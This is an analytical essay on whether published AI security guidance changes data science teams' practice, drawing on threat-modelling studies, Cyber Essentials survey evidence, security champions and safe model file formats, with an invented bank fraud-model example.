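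Each participant took a one-hour class in Center of Gravity analysis, a method from military planning, and then spent up to an hour with an interviewer applying it to their own job. Participants first stated what the organisation wanted to achieve and identified the asset on which everything else depended. They listed what this asset did and what it needed, then worked out what could deprive it of each need and who or what could cause that. Finally, they wrote a plan to prevent it. At the bank, the asset might be the fraud model, which needs correctly labelled payments. A bribed employee could supply false labels, so the plan might have a second person check a sample of the labels.

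The exercise took just under 37 minutes on average and produced 147 proposed measures. Participants considered 33% of these new to the organisation and another 31% improvements to existing measures. The paper's introduction describes all 64% as "new and unimplemented", which overstates the result. Two of the organisation's leaders judged that 24 of the 25 plans would address the threats, but that only 16 were detailed enough to carry out immediately. After 30 days, 20 participants said they used ideas from threat modelling in their daily work. Of the five who didn't, four were too busy with urgent tasks.

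Stevens and colleagues then examined 120 days of system logs and incident reports. The organisation had installed 1,331 sensors on computers it had not previously monitored, and these revealed 541 intrusion attempts. New login checks stopped attackers from taking over five privileged accounts. In a 24-hour trial, outside researchers found three flaws in a public web server, which staff repaired. This is stronger evidence than exists for most security training, because it doesn't depend on participants' opinions.

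However, the study had no comparison group. The extra sensors would have found the same intrusions if a manager had simply ordered them, and the organisation might have added them anyway. The participants were also volunteers whose job was already to defend the city. A data science team would have less reason to be enthusiastic, and its successes could be harder to count because an attack on a model may leave no clear trace in a log.

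The study gives only limited support to the idea of a common language. Participants said they could explain threats better to their leaders, but Stevens and colleagues only hypothesize that a single method might give different departments a shared language. Colleagues can still disagree about which asset is most important. Sixteen of 18 technicians chose a digital tool such as a firewall or server, while four of six people in support roles chose something like relationships, funding or policies. Data scientists would probably choose the model or its data.

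The method's vocabulary was also an obstacle. After 30 days, only 13 of the 25 could correctly identify a "critical capability", one of the method's central terms. If security staff have trouble with these terms, a security manager should ask data scientists the questions in plain English.

One participant, a data engineer, raised the risk of corrupted data, as did a security analyst, and the organisation began checking the integrity of software updates from its suppliers. This is a single example, but it suggests what people who work with data could contribute.

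### Security in the documents data scientists already write

Instead of giving data scientists a new document, a security team could add to one they already know. Many write model cards, which are short standard descriptions of a model that cover its intended use, its training data, its performance and so on. A datasheet does the same for a dataset. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, points out that the standard versions have no section on security and proposes one for model cards with five parts:

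- Risk analysis records how sensitive the data is, who can reach the model and what an attacker could gain.
- Training and evaluation data covers the data's sources and any protection against tampering.
- Model security lists defences built into the model, and says whether it carries a watermark to prove its origin.
- Stealing and inference covers the number of queries allowed in a given time, logins and the monitoring of users' behaviour.
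- Security testing says whether anyone has attacked the model as a test, and with what result.

Datasheets would include a few extra questions, such as whether the dataset's purpose makes it a likely target and whether anyone has attacked it.

A section like this could work as a boundary object, a shared reference that each team can use for its own work without having to read the other's manuals. At the bank, the data science team would use the entry on query limits to decide how many attempts to allow in its test attacks, and the security team would use it to set an alert.

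But data scientists often neglect the existing sections. Liang and colleagues, whom Appel cites, found that fewer than half of the models they studied had a card, and fewer than 20% of cards had anything in the section on risks, limitations and biases. A security section could easily stay empty too. Appel also warns that a public card could help attackers, and that the person filling it in may not know the answers and might enter false ones. The bank could keep the section internal and let data scientists write "unknown", with the name of someone who will find out.

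Appel did not test the proposal but suggests how a company could. The company would require some employees to use the new section, then attack their systems and other employees' systems in the same way and compare how often the attacks succeed. It should pick those employees at random, because volunteers would probably build safer models anyway.

### One clause and one fraud model

An invented example shows how the bank's two teams could use a sentence of guidance to make a decision. The fraud model scores one million payments a day and wrongly flags 0.5% of them, so staff carry out 5,000 needless reviews a day, each costing £3.

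The security manager starts with one clause, NCSC and CISA's request for security evaluation before release, and brings it to a data scientist whose team is planning the next version of the model. Microsoft's *Securing AI and ML projects* similarly recommends that financial firms involve security leaders from the beginning, partly to avoid delays at the end, and let security staff learn how data scientists spend their days.

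The data scientist cannot calculate a "security evaluation", so after some discussion the two teams restate it as a failure she can measure, in which the model refuses a fraudulent payment but then accepts a slightly changed version. She takes 1,000 past frauds that the model caught, and testers alter details that a criminal controls, such as the amount and the time. The model accepts 60 of the frauds within two altered attempts and 300 within 20. Data scientists already measure recall, the share of frauds a model catches, and she now has a version of it that accounts for criminals who keep trying.

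Next they agree on a threat model. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason to start with the most serious losses instead of listing every conceivable attack. In its industrial case study, participants who considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats as those who left it until last. The second group finished earlier and found more medium- and low-priority threats. The bank's fraud analysts can say which losses matter most. According to MITRE's *Blog Posts* page, the Fight Fraud Framework gives fraud and security staff a shared structure for describing incidents.

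The finished threat model has four lines, and each team uses them differently.

| What they agree | What the security team does with it | What the data science team does with it |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker has stolen card numbers and shops online | Looks for devices that try many cards | Chooses past online frauds as test cases |
| The attacker sees only whether a payment goes through | Keeps the model's scores out of messages to shops | Gives testers the same limited information |
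| The attacker changes refused payments and tries again | Sets an alert for repeated attempts | Measures recall after repeated attempts |
| Each successful fraud costs £150 on average | Ranks this threat against others | Compares the loss with the cost of false alarms |

The security manager first suggests adversarial training. The data scientist estimates that it would raise false alarms from 0.5% to 0.6% of payments. The manager calculates that this increase, which at first sounded negligible to her, would mean 1,000 more reviews a day, at a cost of £3,000 a day or about £1.1 million a year. She also finds in the bank's records an average of 12 frauds a day that succeeded after a similar payment had failed. Together they cost £1,800 a day. Even if adversarial training prevented all of them, the bank would lose £1,200 a day on it.

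The manager then proposes a limit on repeated attempts. After ten refused payments at one online shop within an hour, the bank would hold further payments there until someone had checked them. The data scientist objects that a large shop has more than ten refusals in any busy hour, mostly because honest customers mistype a number or have too little money. She runs the rule on last month's payments and finds it would have held 9,000 honest payments a day. A criminal could also avoid it by moving to another shop.

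The data scientist instead suggests counting similar refused payments from the same phone or computer, and holding the next one after three refusals. On last month's data, this would have held only 200 honest payments a day. The manager points out that criminals can switch phones, so they add an alert that flags the same pattern across many devices without holding any payments. The data scientist also wants the bank to store every held payment with the result of the check, because the next version of the model couldn't otherwise learn from these attacks.

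| Option | Extra honest payments to review each day | Daily cost at £3 each | Frauds it must prevent each day to pay for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1,000 | £3,000 | 20 |
| Limit for each shop | 9,000 | £27,000 | 180 |
| Limit for each device | 200 | £600 | 4 |

These figures leave out computing and set-up costs. They also depend on the data scientist having time for the work and access to the payment records. If the data scientist had lacked either, the manager might have introduced the limit for shops, and the data scientists would have had good reason to distrust the next request.

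The teams then run a four-week trial with the limit on a randomly chosen half of devices. They agree in advance to keep the limit if it would prevent at least four frauds a day across the whole bank and hold no more than 250 honest payments. At the usual rate, each half should have 168 frauds of this kind. Suppose that, once customers have had time to dispute their payments, the bank counts 168 in the half without the limit and 70 in the half with it. The difference is 98 in four weeks, or seven a day if the limit applied to every device. The limit would then save £1,050 a day and cost about £600. If the count in the half without the limit had been well above 168, the teams would have had to consider whether criminals had moved to those devices.

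The limit also cuts the share of caught frauds that later succeed in the first test from 30% to 6%, because a criminal with one device now gets only two altered attempts after the first refusal. The head of card payments, who owns the risk, had set the maximum at 10% before the test. The result doesn't cover a criminal with ten phones, who would get more attempts, so the security team has to watch the alert.

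The data scientist records all this in the security section of the model card, including the clause, the threat model and the results. She also records that the bank will use the limit for devices and not adversarial training, and that the head of card payments made this decision. She will repeat the test after each major update, and the security manager will report monthly on the alert. If frauds after repeated attempts exceed 20 a day despite the limit, the teams will reconsider adversarial training, because it could then pay for itself.

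## Whether guidance changes what teams do

The example of the bank's two teams, who turned one clause of guidance into a limit that prevented fraud, is invented. None of the studies described so far measured a real data science team before and after it received published AI security guidance. The closest evidence comes from ordinary software developers, from surveys, and from Cyber Essentials, a British security certificate that predates all of the AI guidance.

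### The year after a security test

The sceptics' main evidence is *Can security become a routine?* (Poller, Kocksch and colleagues, 2017), a study of a group of developers after outside consultants had tested its product and trained its staff. The developers came to understand security better but did not manage to change their routines. *Penetration Tests a Turning Point in Security Practices?* (Türpe, Kocksch and Poller, 2016) reports early results from what is evidently the same fieldwork.

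The group had 37 members in seven teams in Asia, Europe and North America. It made a web dashboard for analysing business processes at a large software company. The teams used Scrum, a method in which small teams organise their own work and take tasks from a list managers have ranked by business value.

The consultants spent two months on a penetration test, in which experts attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. They reported 56 flaws through the developers' task-tracking system and rated 24 of them critical. A month later, 23 of the developers attended a three-day workshop with hacking exercises.

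Before the workshop, the developers had fixed only 4% of the flaws, and eight of the 12 who answered a questionnaire had not looked at the test results. They fixed about 77% in the two months after it. Türpe and colleagues could not tell whether the workshop or the approaching release led to these fixes. The remaining flaws took more than four months to fix.

The developers fixed almost all the flaws, but the researchers found few other changes. They read the group's meeting minutes and internal wiki, and interviewed 14 members six to ten months after the workshop. One team had added some general items to a checklist, such as to "think about whether the feature may have introduced new security vulnerabilities". Many interviewees said they were more aware of security, but they couldn't name a specific change in their daily work or anyone responsible for the product's security.

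Developers and managers each left security to the other. The developers got no extra time for it and expected no credit. "If we did not do it, nobody would notice," one said. The managers put new features first because customers didn't ask for security, and they thought trained, self-organising teams would take care of it. Türpe and Poller (2017) trace part of this problem to Scrum, which suits explicit requirements, whereas security often goes unstated and takes more work than fixing bugs.

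The 56 flaws got attention because managers could count them. They wanted to get the "number down" to argue their case inside the company. Nobody kept a similar count of features that developers had designed without considering an attacker. Poller and colleagues add that the developers admitted the need for change but defended the organisational structure that prevented it, a problem that more training would probably not have solved.

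This evidence comes from one group of developers who were not data scientists, and there was no comparison group. Some of them may also have changed how they thought about their code without recording it in a wiki. But the consultants found flaws in the developers' own product, which is much more help than a published document could give. If that did not change the developers' routine, a document from a security agency is unlikely to do so by itself.

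The study is weaker evidence against guidance that a customer or supervisor enforces, because nobody with power over these teams demanded a new routine. One developer wished that someone would make security a requirement "from above". The workshop also left a gap that good guidance could fill. The consultant explained attacks well but rarely joined discussions about fixing the flaws, and he did not settle who should do what afterwards.

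Written advice can affect programmers' work if they use it while doing the task. Mink and colleagues cite research by Acar and colleagues in which Android developers who could consult only Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, wrote significantly less secure code than those who had the official documentation or books. The research compared sources of advice, so it can't show how much better any of them is than none. Still, it suggests that the bank should put its advice on safe file formats in the instructions data scientists open when they save a model, not in a separate security manual.

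### How many organisations have AI security practices

For the yearly *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office surveyed 2,112 businesses. Of these, 31% were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of that group, 24% had security practices or processes to manage the risks of using AI, which is about 7% of all businesses surveyed.

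The 24% includes companies that were only considering AI and had little to protect yet. A "practice" could also be a rule against pasting customer records into a chatbot, so the figure doesn't measure how many data science teams test their models.

The World Economic Forum reports a far higher figure, 64% with a process for checking AI tools, but it asked a different question. DSIT's sample also represents all British businesses, most of which are very small and have no data science team, so its 24% is a poor benchmark for a bank.

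Neither survey can show that guidance caused these practices. The World Economic Forum's figure rose sharply while agencies were publishing new documents, but companies were also using more AI and reading more about its failures. DSIT's figures on general security are more useful because they can be used to compare knowing about a scheme with doing what it recommends. Cyber Essentials requires measures in five areas: firewalls, secure settings, access control, malware protection, and prompt updates.

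| | All businesses | Large businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Have measures in all five areas | 24% | 70% |
| Hold the Cyber Essentials certificate | 5% | 35% |
| Gave staff security training or awareness sessions in the past year | 19% | 84% |

Only 17% of all businesses recognised Cyber Essentials when the interviewer named it, fewer than had measures in all five areas, so some businesses must have taken the recommended steps without knowing the scheme. They may have chosen the measures for their own reasons, or a supplier may have set them up. Almost half of businesses used an outside security provider, and 27% named outside consultants or providers as a source of advice, while only 1% named NCSC without prompting.

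Low awareness of guidance is thus poor evidence that it has no effect, because a consultant who has read it can change what many companies do even if nobody there has read it. AI guidance could likewise affect data science teams that haven't read it if the companies that sell their software follow it.

But improvements don't always last. After rising the year before, the share of small businesses that had assessed their security risks fell from 48% to 41% in a year, and the share with a formal security policy fell from 59% to 52%. A researcher who surveyed these companies only during the rise might have concluded that the advice worked.

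### What Cyber Essentials can show about guidance

Cyber Essentials is a favourable case for guidance because its requirements are few and specific, companies can get a certificate for meeting them, and some customers insist on one. For the basic certificate, a company assesses itself and an outside body verifies the assessment. The "Plus" version adds independent testing. These features do not make the scheme a model for protecting machine learning, but people have studied its effects for longer than those of AI security guidance.

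For DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 organisations that held the certificate or had let it lapse, and 516 that had never had it. Of the first group, 85% believed the scheme had directly improved their understanding of security risks. About three quarters had taken steps beyond its requirements.

The same organisations thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the required measures without the certificate. If they were right, the scheme changed little about what they did. But DSIT suspects some overconfidence, because certificate holders said in interviews that the process had revealed weaknesses they hadn't known about. Organisations without the certificate also rated their own understanding highly. People are evidently bad at estimating what they would otherwise have done, so these answers can't show whether the scheme changed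 what organisations did.

The most impressive figures come from insurance. The evaluation cites an NCSC finding that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than others with the same insurance policy. *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a UK government speech from the same day as the evaluation, says certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a claim and presents this as proof that the scheme works.

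Careful organisations are more likely to apply for a certificate, so a lower claim rate among certified organisations doesn't prove that the certificate works. An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Of 2,000 companies, half are careful and half are careless. Each year, 1% of the careful companies and 5% of the careless ones make a claim, whether or not they hold a certificate.

| | Certified | Not certified |
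|---|---|---|
| Careful companies | 900 | 100 |
| Careless companies | 100 | 900 |
| Expected claims in a year | 14 | 46 |

Certified companies could make 70% fewer claims even if the certificate prevented none, though the real figures may still reflect some benefit. Research cited in the evaluation found that the required measures stopped 99% of the internet-based weaknesses it tested. That supports the measures but doesn't show whether the scheme persuaded anyone to adopt them.

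Certificate holders in the evaluation were also more concerned about an attack, rating their concern at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for organisations that had never been certified. DSIT takes this as a sign that the scheme raises awareness of risk, but organisations that were already worried may equally have been the ones that applied. Likewise, a company that adopts AI guidance early will probably have managers who are more worried, more security staff and a larger budget than one that doesn't.

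Organisations that certified because they had to would make a better test, since they are not necessarily especially cautious. The most common main reason for certifying, given by 35% of certificate holders, was that government contracts required it. This supports the mandate view, since the certificate spread partly through customers with the power to demand it. Comparing the measures each of these organisations had before and after the contract would show much more clearly what the requirement changed.

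Some organisations also used the advice without any such pressure. Among organisations that had never held the certificate, 13% said they had used its published guidance to strengthen their security. The guidance costs little to distribute, so even a small effect could be worthwhile.

### Security champions

A security champion is a member of a development or data science team who promotes security within it. The developers Türpe and colleagues studied had no security champion, so nobody was responsible for objecting when managers ranked features above security.

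Mink and colleagues recommend champions for data science teams. They cite research on software teams in which champions made developers more aware of security, got them to talk to security staff and encouraged them to adopt protections. They also cite a survey of app developers in which involving a security expert was a key factor in more frequent security updates. Fewer than a quarter of those developers had access to one.

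Mink and colleagues call champions "proven effective", but that claim is too strong for data science teams. The effects they list concern culture and adoption, and Türpe and colleagues found that a team can become more aware of security without changing how it works. Champions are also often volunteers, so a team that has one may have been more interested in security from the start. The same difficulty applies to Cyber Essentials.

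A champion does have an advantage over a document in introducing tools. According to research that Mink and colleagues cite, whether developers adopt a security tool depends heavily on hearing about it and trusting the person who recommends it. Recommendations from personal and workplace contacts work best. None of the 21 practitioners in their own study knew of any tool for defending models, although several free ones existed. A champion could run one on the team's current model and show colleagues an input that fools the model, which they would find harder to ignore than a link.

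The role can also backfire, as Mink and colleagues warn that relying on designated experts can lead everyone else to regard security as the champion's job. They recommend that companies also employ or consult someone with expertise in machine learning security, because a champion who is simply an enthusiast may not know how to build a defence.

A champion also needs time for the role. If the bank appoints a data scientist but still judges her only by the models she delivers, she will neglect the role in busy months. The bank could reserve half a day a week for it and include the work in her performance review. She could then use guidance as a list of things to try, and drop the parts that don't suit the team's models.

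### Safe file formats and built-in defences

A secure default doesn't require a data scientist to read guidance, agree with it or remember it. Saved models are the clearest example.

Python, the programming language most data scientists use, has a built-in way of saving objects, called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object. Some of these can make Python call a function, because stored values alone aren't always enough to rebuild a complicated object. An attacker can therefore write a file that makes Python run a command on the user's computer, such as one that sends the attacker the user's passwords. Python runs the command while loading the file, before anyone uses the model. The file can still produce a working model, so the data scientist may notice nothing.

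Safetensors, a format developed by the model-sharing company Hugging Face, contains no such instructions. The file begins with a header that lists the name, type, dimensions and position of each block of numbers in the model. The numbers follow, and the loading program copies them into memory. The format cannot name a function, so an attacker has nowhere to put the command.

Safe loading has spread partly because popular software made it the default. Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library now saves models as safetensors files by default. PyTorch's own format still uses pickle, but since version 2.6, released in January 2025, its loading function by default accepts only numbers and a limited set of approved object types. Data scientists who installed the update got this protection even if they had never heard of the danger.

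The change is incomplete. Many older models remain available as pickle files, and converting one usually means opening it, which people should do only on an isolated computer if they don't trust the source. Safetensors also works only for models made up of blocks of numbers. Data scientists often build fraud models from decision trees, using a library such as scikit-learn, and save them with pickle or a related tool. The bank could therefore store its language models in a safe format while still keeping its fraud model in a file that could run code.

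The practitioners that Mink and colleagues interviewed wanted more protections of this kind. Many said they would look for a ready-made defence if they had to protect a model. One would search for a Python package, and another would start with the functions in Google Cloud, where he already ran his model. An engineer said that reproducing the results of research papers was "never straightforward". Another participant thought that many more people would learn about attacks on models if a library as popular as TensorFlow mentioned them.

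This was a wish, and the researchers didn't observe anyone using such a defence. It is also easier to fulfil for some protections than others. A safe file format has few drawbacks, so a library's developers can switch it on for everybody. Adversarial training has larger drawbacks, and somebody has to decide which changes an attacker could make to the inputs. A library can offer it as an option, but the bank's two teams would still need to discuss false alarms and losses.

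Defaults can also make people complacent. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues encountered the mistaken belief that popular toolkits already protect models against attack. That belief becomes easier to hold as libraries add real protections. A data scientist who knows that the software blocks malicious files might conclude that it also blocks poisoned data.

The success of defaults suggests that a government agency could persuade the developers of a few popular libraries to make a safe format the default, rather than trying to reach and persuade every data scientist. Most users would then follow without having to make a decision. The same applies inside the bank, where one engineer who maintains the shared software could achieve more than a course for the whole data science team.

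### Whether incidents have more effect than documents

Security staff sometimes say that nothing changes until after a breach. DSIT's survey partly supports this. Of the businesses that had identified a breach or attack in the past year, 61% took some action to prevent another, most often a change in training or in how staff worked. But the survey counts phishing emails as attacks, and the median cost of a business's most disruptive incident was £0. Many of these incidents were too minor to force a change, so 61% is fairly high.

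Attacks on other companies had less effect. Interviewees told DSIT that recent, widely reported attacks had made security a higher priority in their organisations, yet the share of businesses that trained staff stayed at 19%. Among large businesses it rose from 76% to 84%, but the increase was not statistically significant. A security manager who shows data scientists a headline about another firm will therefore probably prompt discussion but little change in what they do.

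A penetration test resembles an incident without the damage, because people see their own product fail. In the study by Türpe and colleagues, developers fixed the flaws the testers had found, then returned to their usual work. A real incident may likewise get particular flaws fixed but do little to change how people build the next product.

Guidance can also help teams make changes after an incident. After a breach, frightened managers may offer money but want a plan first, as they did at a retailer in the study by Moore and colleagues. The bank's security manager could use the guidance to prepare a short list of changes now, with estimates of their cost, and present it after an incident, when everyone is paying attention.

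Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that develop the most capable AI models, have described changes they made after security incidents in the summer of 2026. These are the companies' own accounts of recent decisions, so they are weak evidence that the changes will last. Poller and colleagues could reach their conclusion only because they stayed with the developers long after the repairs.

Laboratories are also more likely than ordinary data science teams to respond strongly. Their models are their main product, so a security failure threatens the whole business. They employ researchers who specialise in attacking models, and they control how their own models are trained. Journalists and governments watch what they do. At a bank or retailer, a model is one tool among many, the data scientists often adapt a model built elsewhere, and an incident may never become public. When a laboratory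 halts work after an incident, we learn that senior managers can choose to put security first, but we learn little about how a five-person team with a sales forecast due that week would respond.

### A study that could settle the matter

The surveys compare organisations that chose to adopt a practice with others that didn't. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* uses a better method. It follows the same organisations over several years and examines how changes in their security policies relate to the effect of incidents. But the organisations still decide when to change their policies, and may change them because they have just hired a new CISO or suffered a breach.

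Researchers could avoid this by introducing guidance to comparable data science teams in stages, in random order. Suppose 24 teams from several companies take part. The researchers observe all of them for three months, then introduce the guidance to six teams, and to another six every three months until all have it. In any month when only some teams have the guidance, the researchers can compare them with the teams still waiting. Companies would be easier to recruit because every team eventually gets the guidance.

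The teams still waiting for the guidance show what would have happened without it. Before the study, for example, teams might fix 40% of known flaws within 60 days. If a well-publicised attack occurs during the study, that share might rise to 65% among teams with the guidance and 55% among those still waiting. The guidance would then account for about 10 percentage points of the improvement, but a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all 25 to it.

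The teams should receive more than a document, since the likely result of e-mailing one is already fairly clear. Each team could get a few requirements from the guidance on its normal task list, with a named person responsible for each. A random half of the teams could also get a trained champion. With only 12 teams in each half, the study would detect a large benefit from champions but could easily miss a modest one. The researchers would also need to assign secure defaults at random, because if the shared software changed for everyone halfway through, they might credit the guidance with the effect.

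They would need at least four measures, because a team can improve on one by getting worse on another.

| Measure | How to collect it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Threat models completed | Outside reviewers read them without knowing which teams have the guidance, and note any change to the model or its software that resulted | Teams may fill in the form without using it |
| Flaws fixed | The same testers spend the same number of days attacking each team's model, at the start and every six months, and record which flaws the team repairs within 60 days | Teams that test more find more flaws, so a plain count would make them look worse |
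| Delivery time | The number of working days from approval of a project to its release | Projects differ in size, and teams may drop difficult ones |
| Workarounds | Anonymous questions about unapproved tools, shared accounts and skipped reviews, along with records of unapproved software | People may hide them if they fear punishment |

The combination of results would matter more than any single one. If teams completed many threat models but fixed no more flaws, the guidance would have produced only formal compliance. If they fixed more flaws but also used more unapproved tools, the company might have exchanged one risk for another. If they fixed more flaws, delivered on time and used no more workarounds than before, sceptical data scientists could still doubt the threat but would have few other objections. The study would be too small to show whether attacks became rarer.

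Data scientists in the same company talk, so a team that is still waiting might hear about the guidance and start early. The researchers could reduce this risk by giving all the teams in one department the same starting date, though they would then need more departments for a fair comparison. Companies that agree to take part will also be unusually interested in security, so the result would apply best to similar companies, even though the random order makes the comparison between teams fair.

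The researchers should keep measuring for at least a year after the last group starts. In the study by Türpe and colleagues, most of the flaws had been fixed two months after the workshop, and an observer who left then might reasonably have called the workshop a success.
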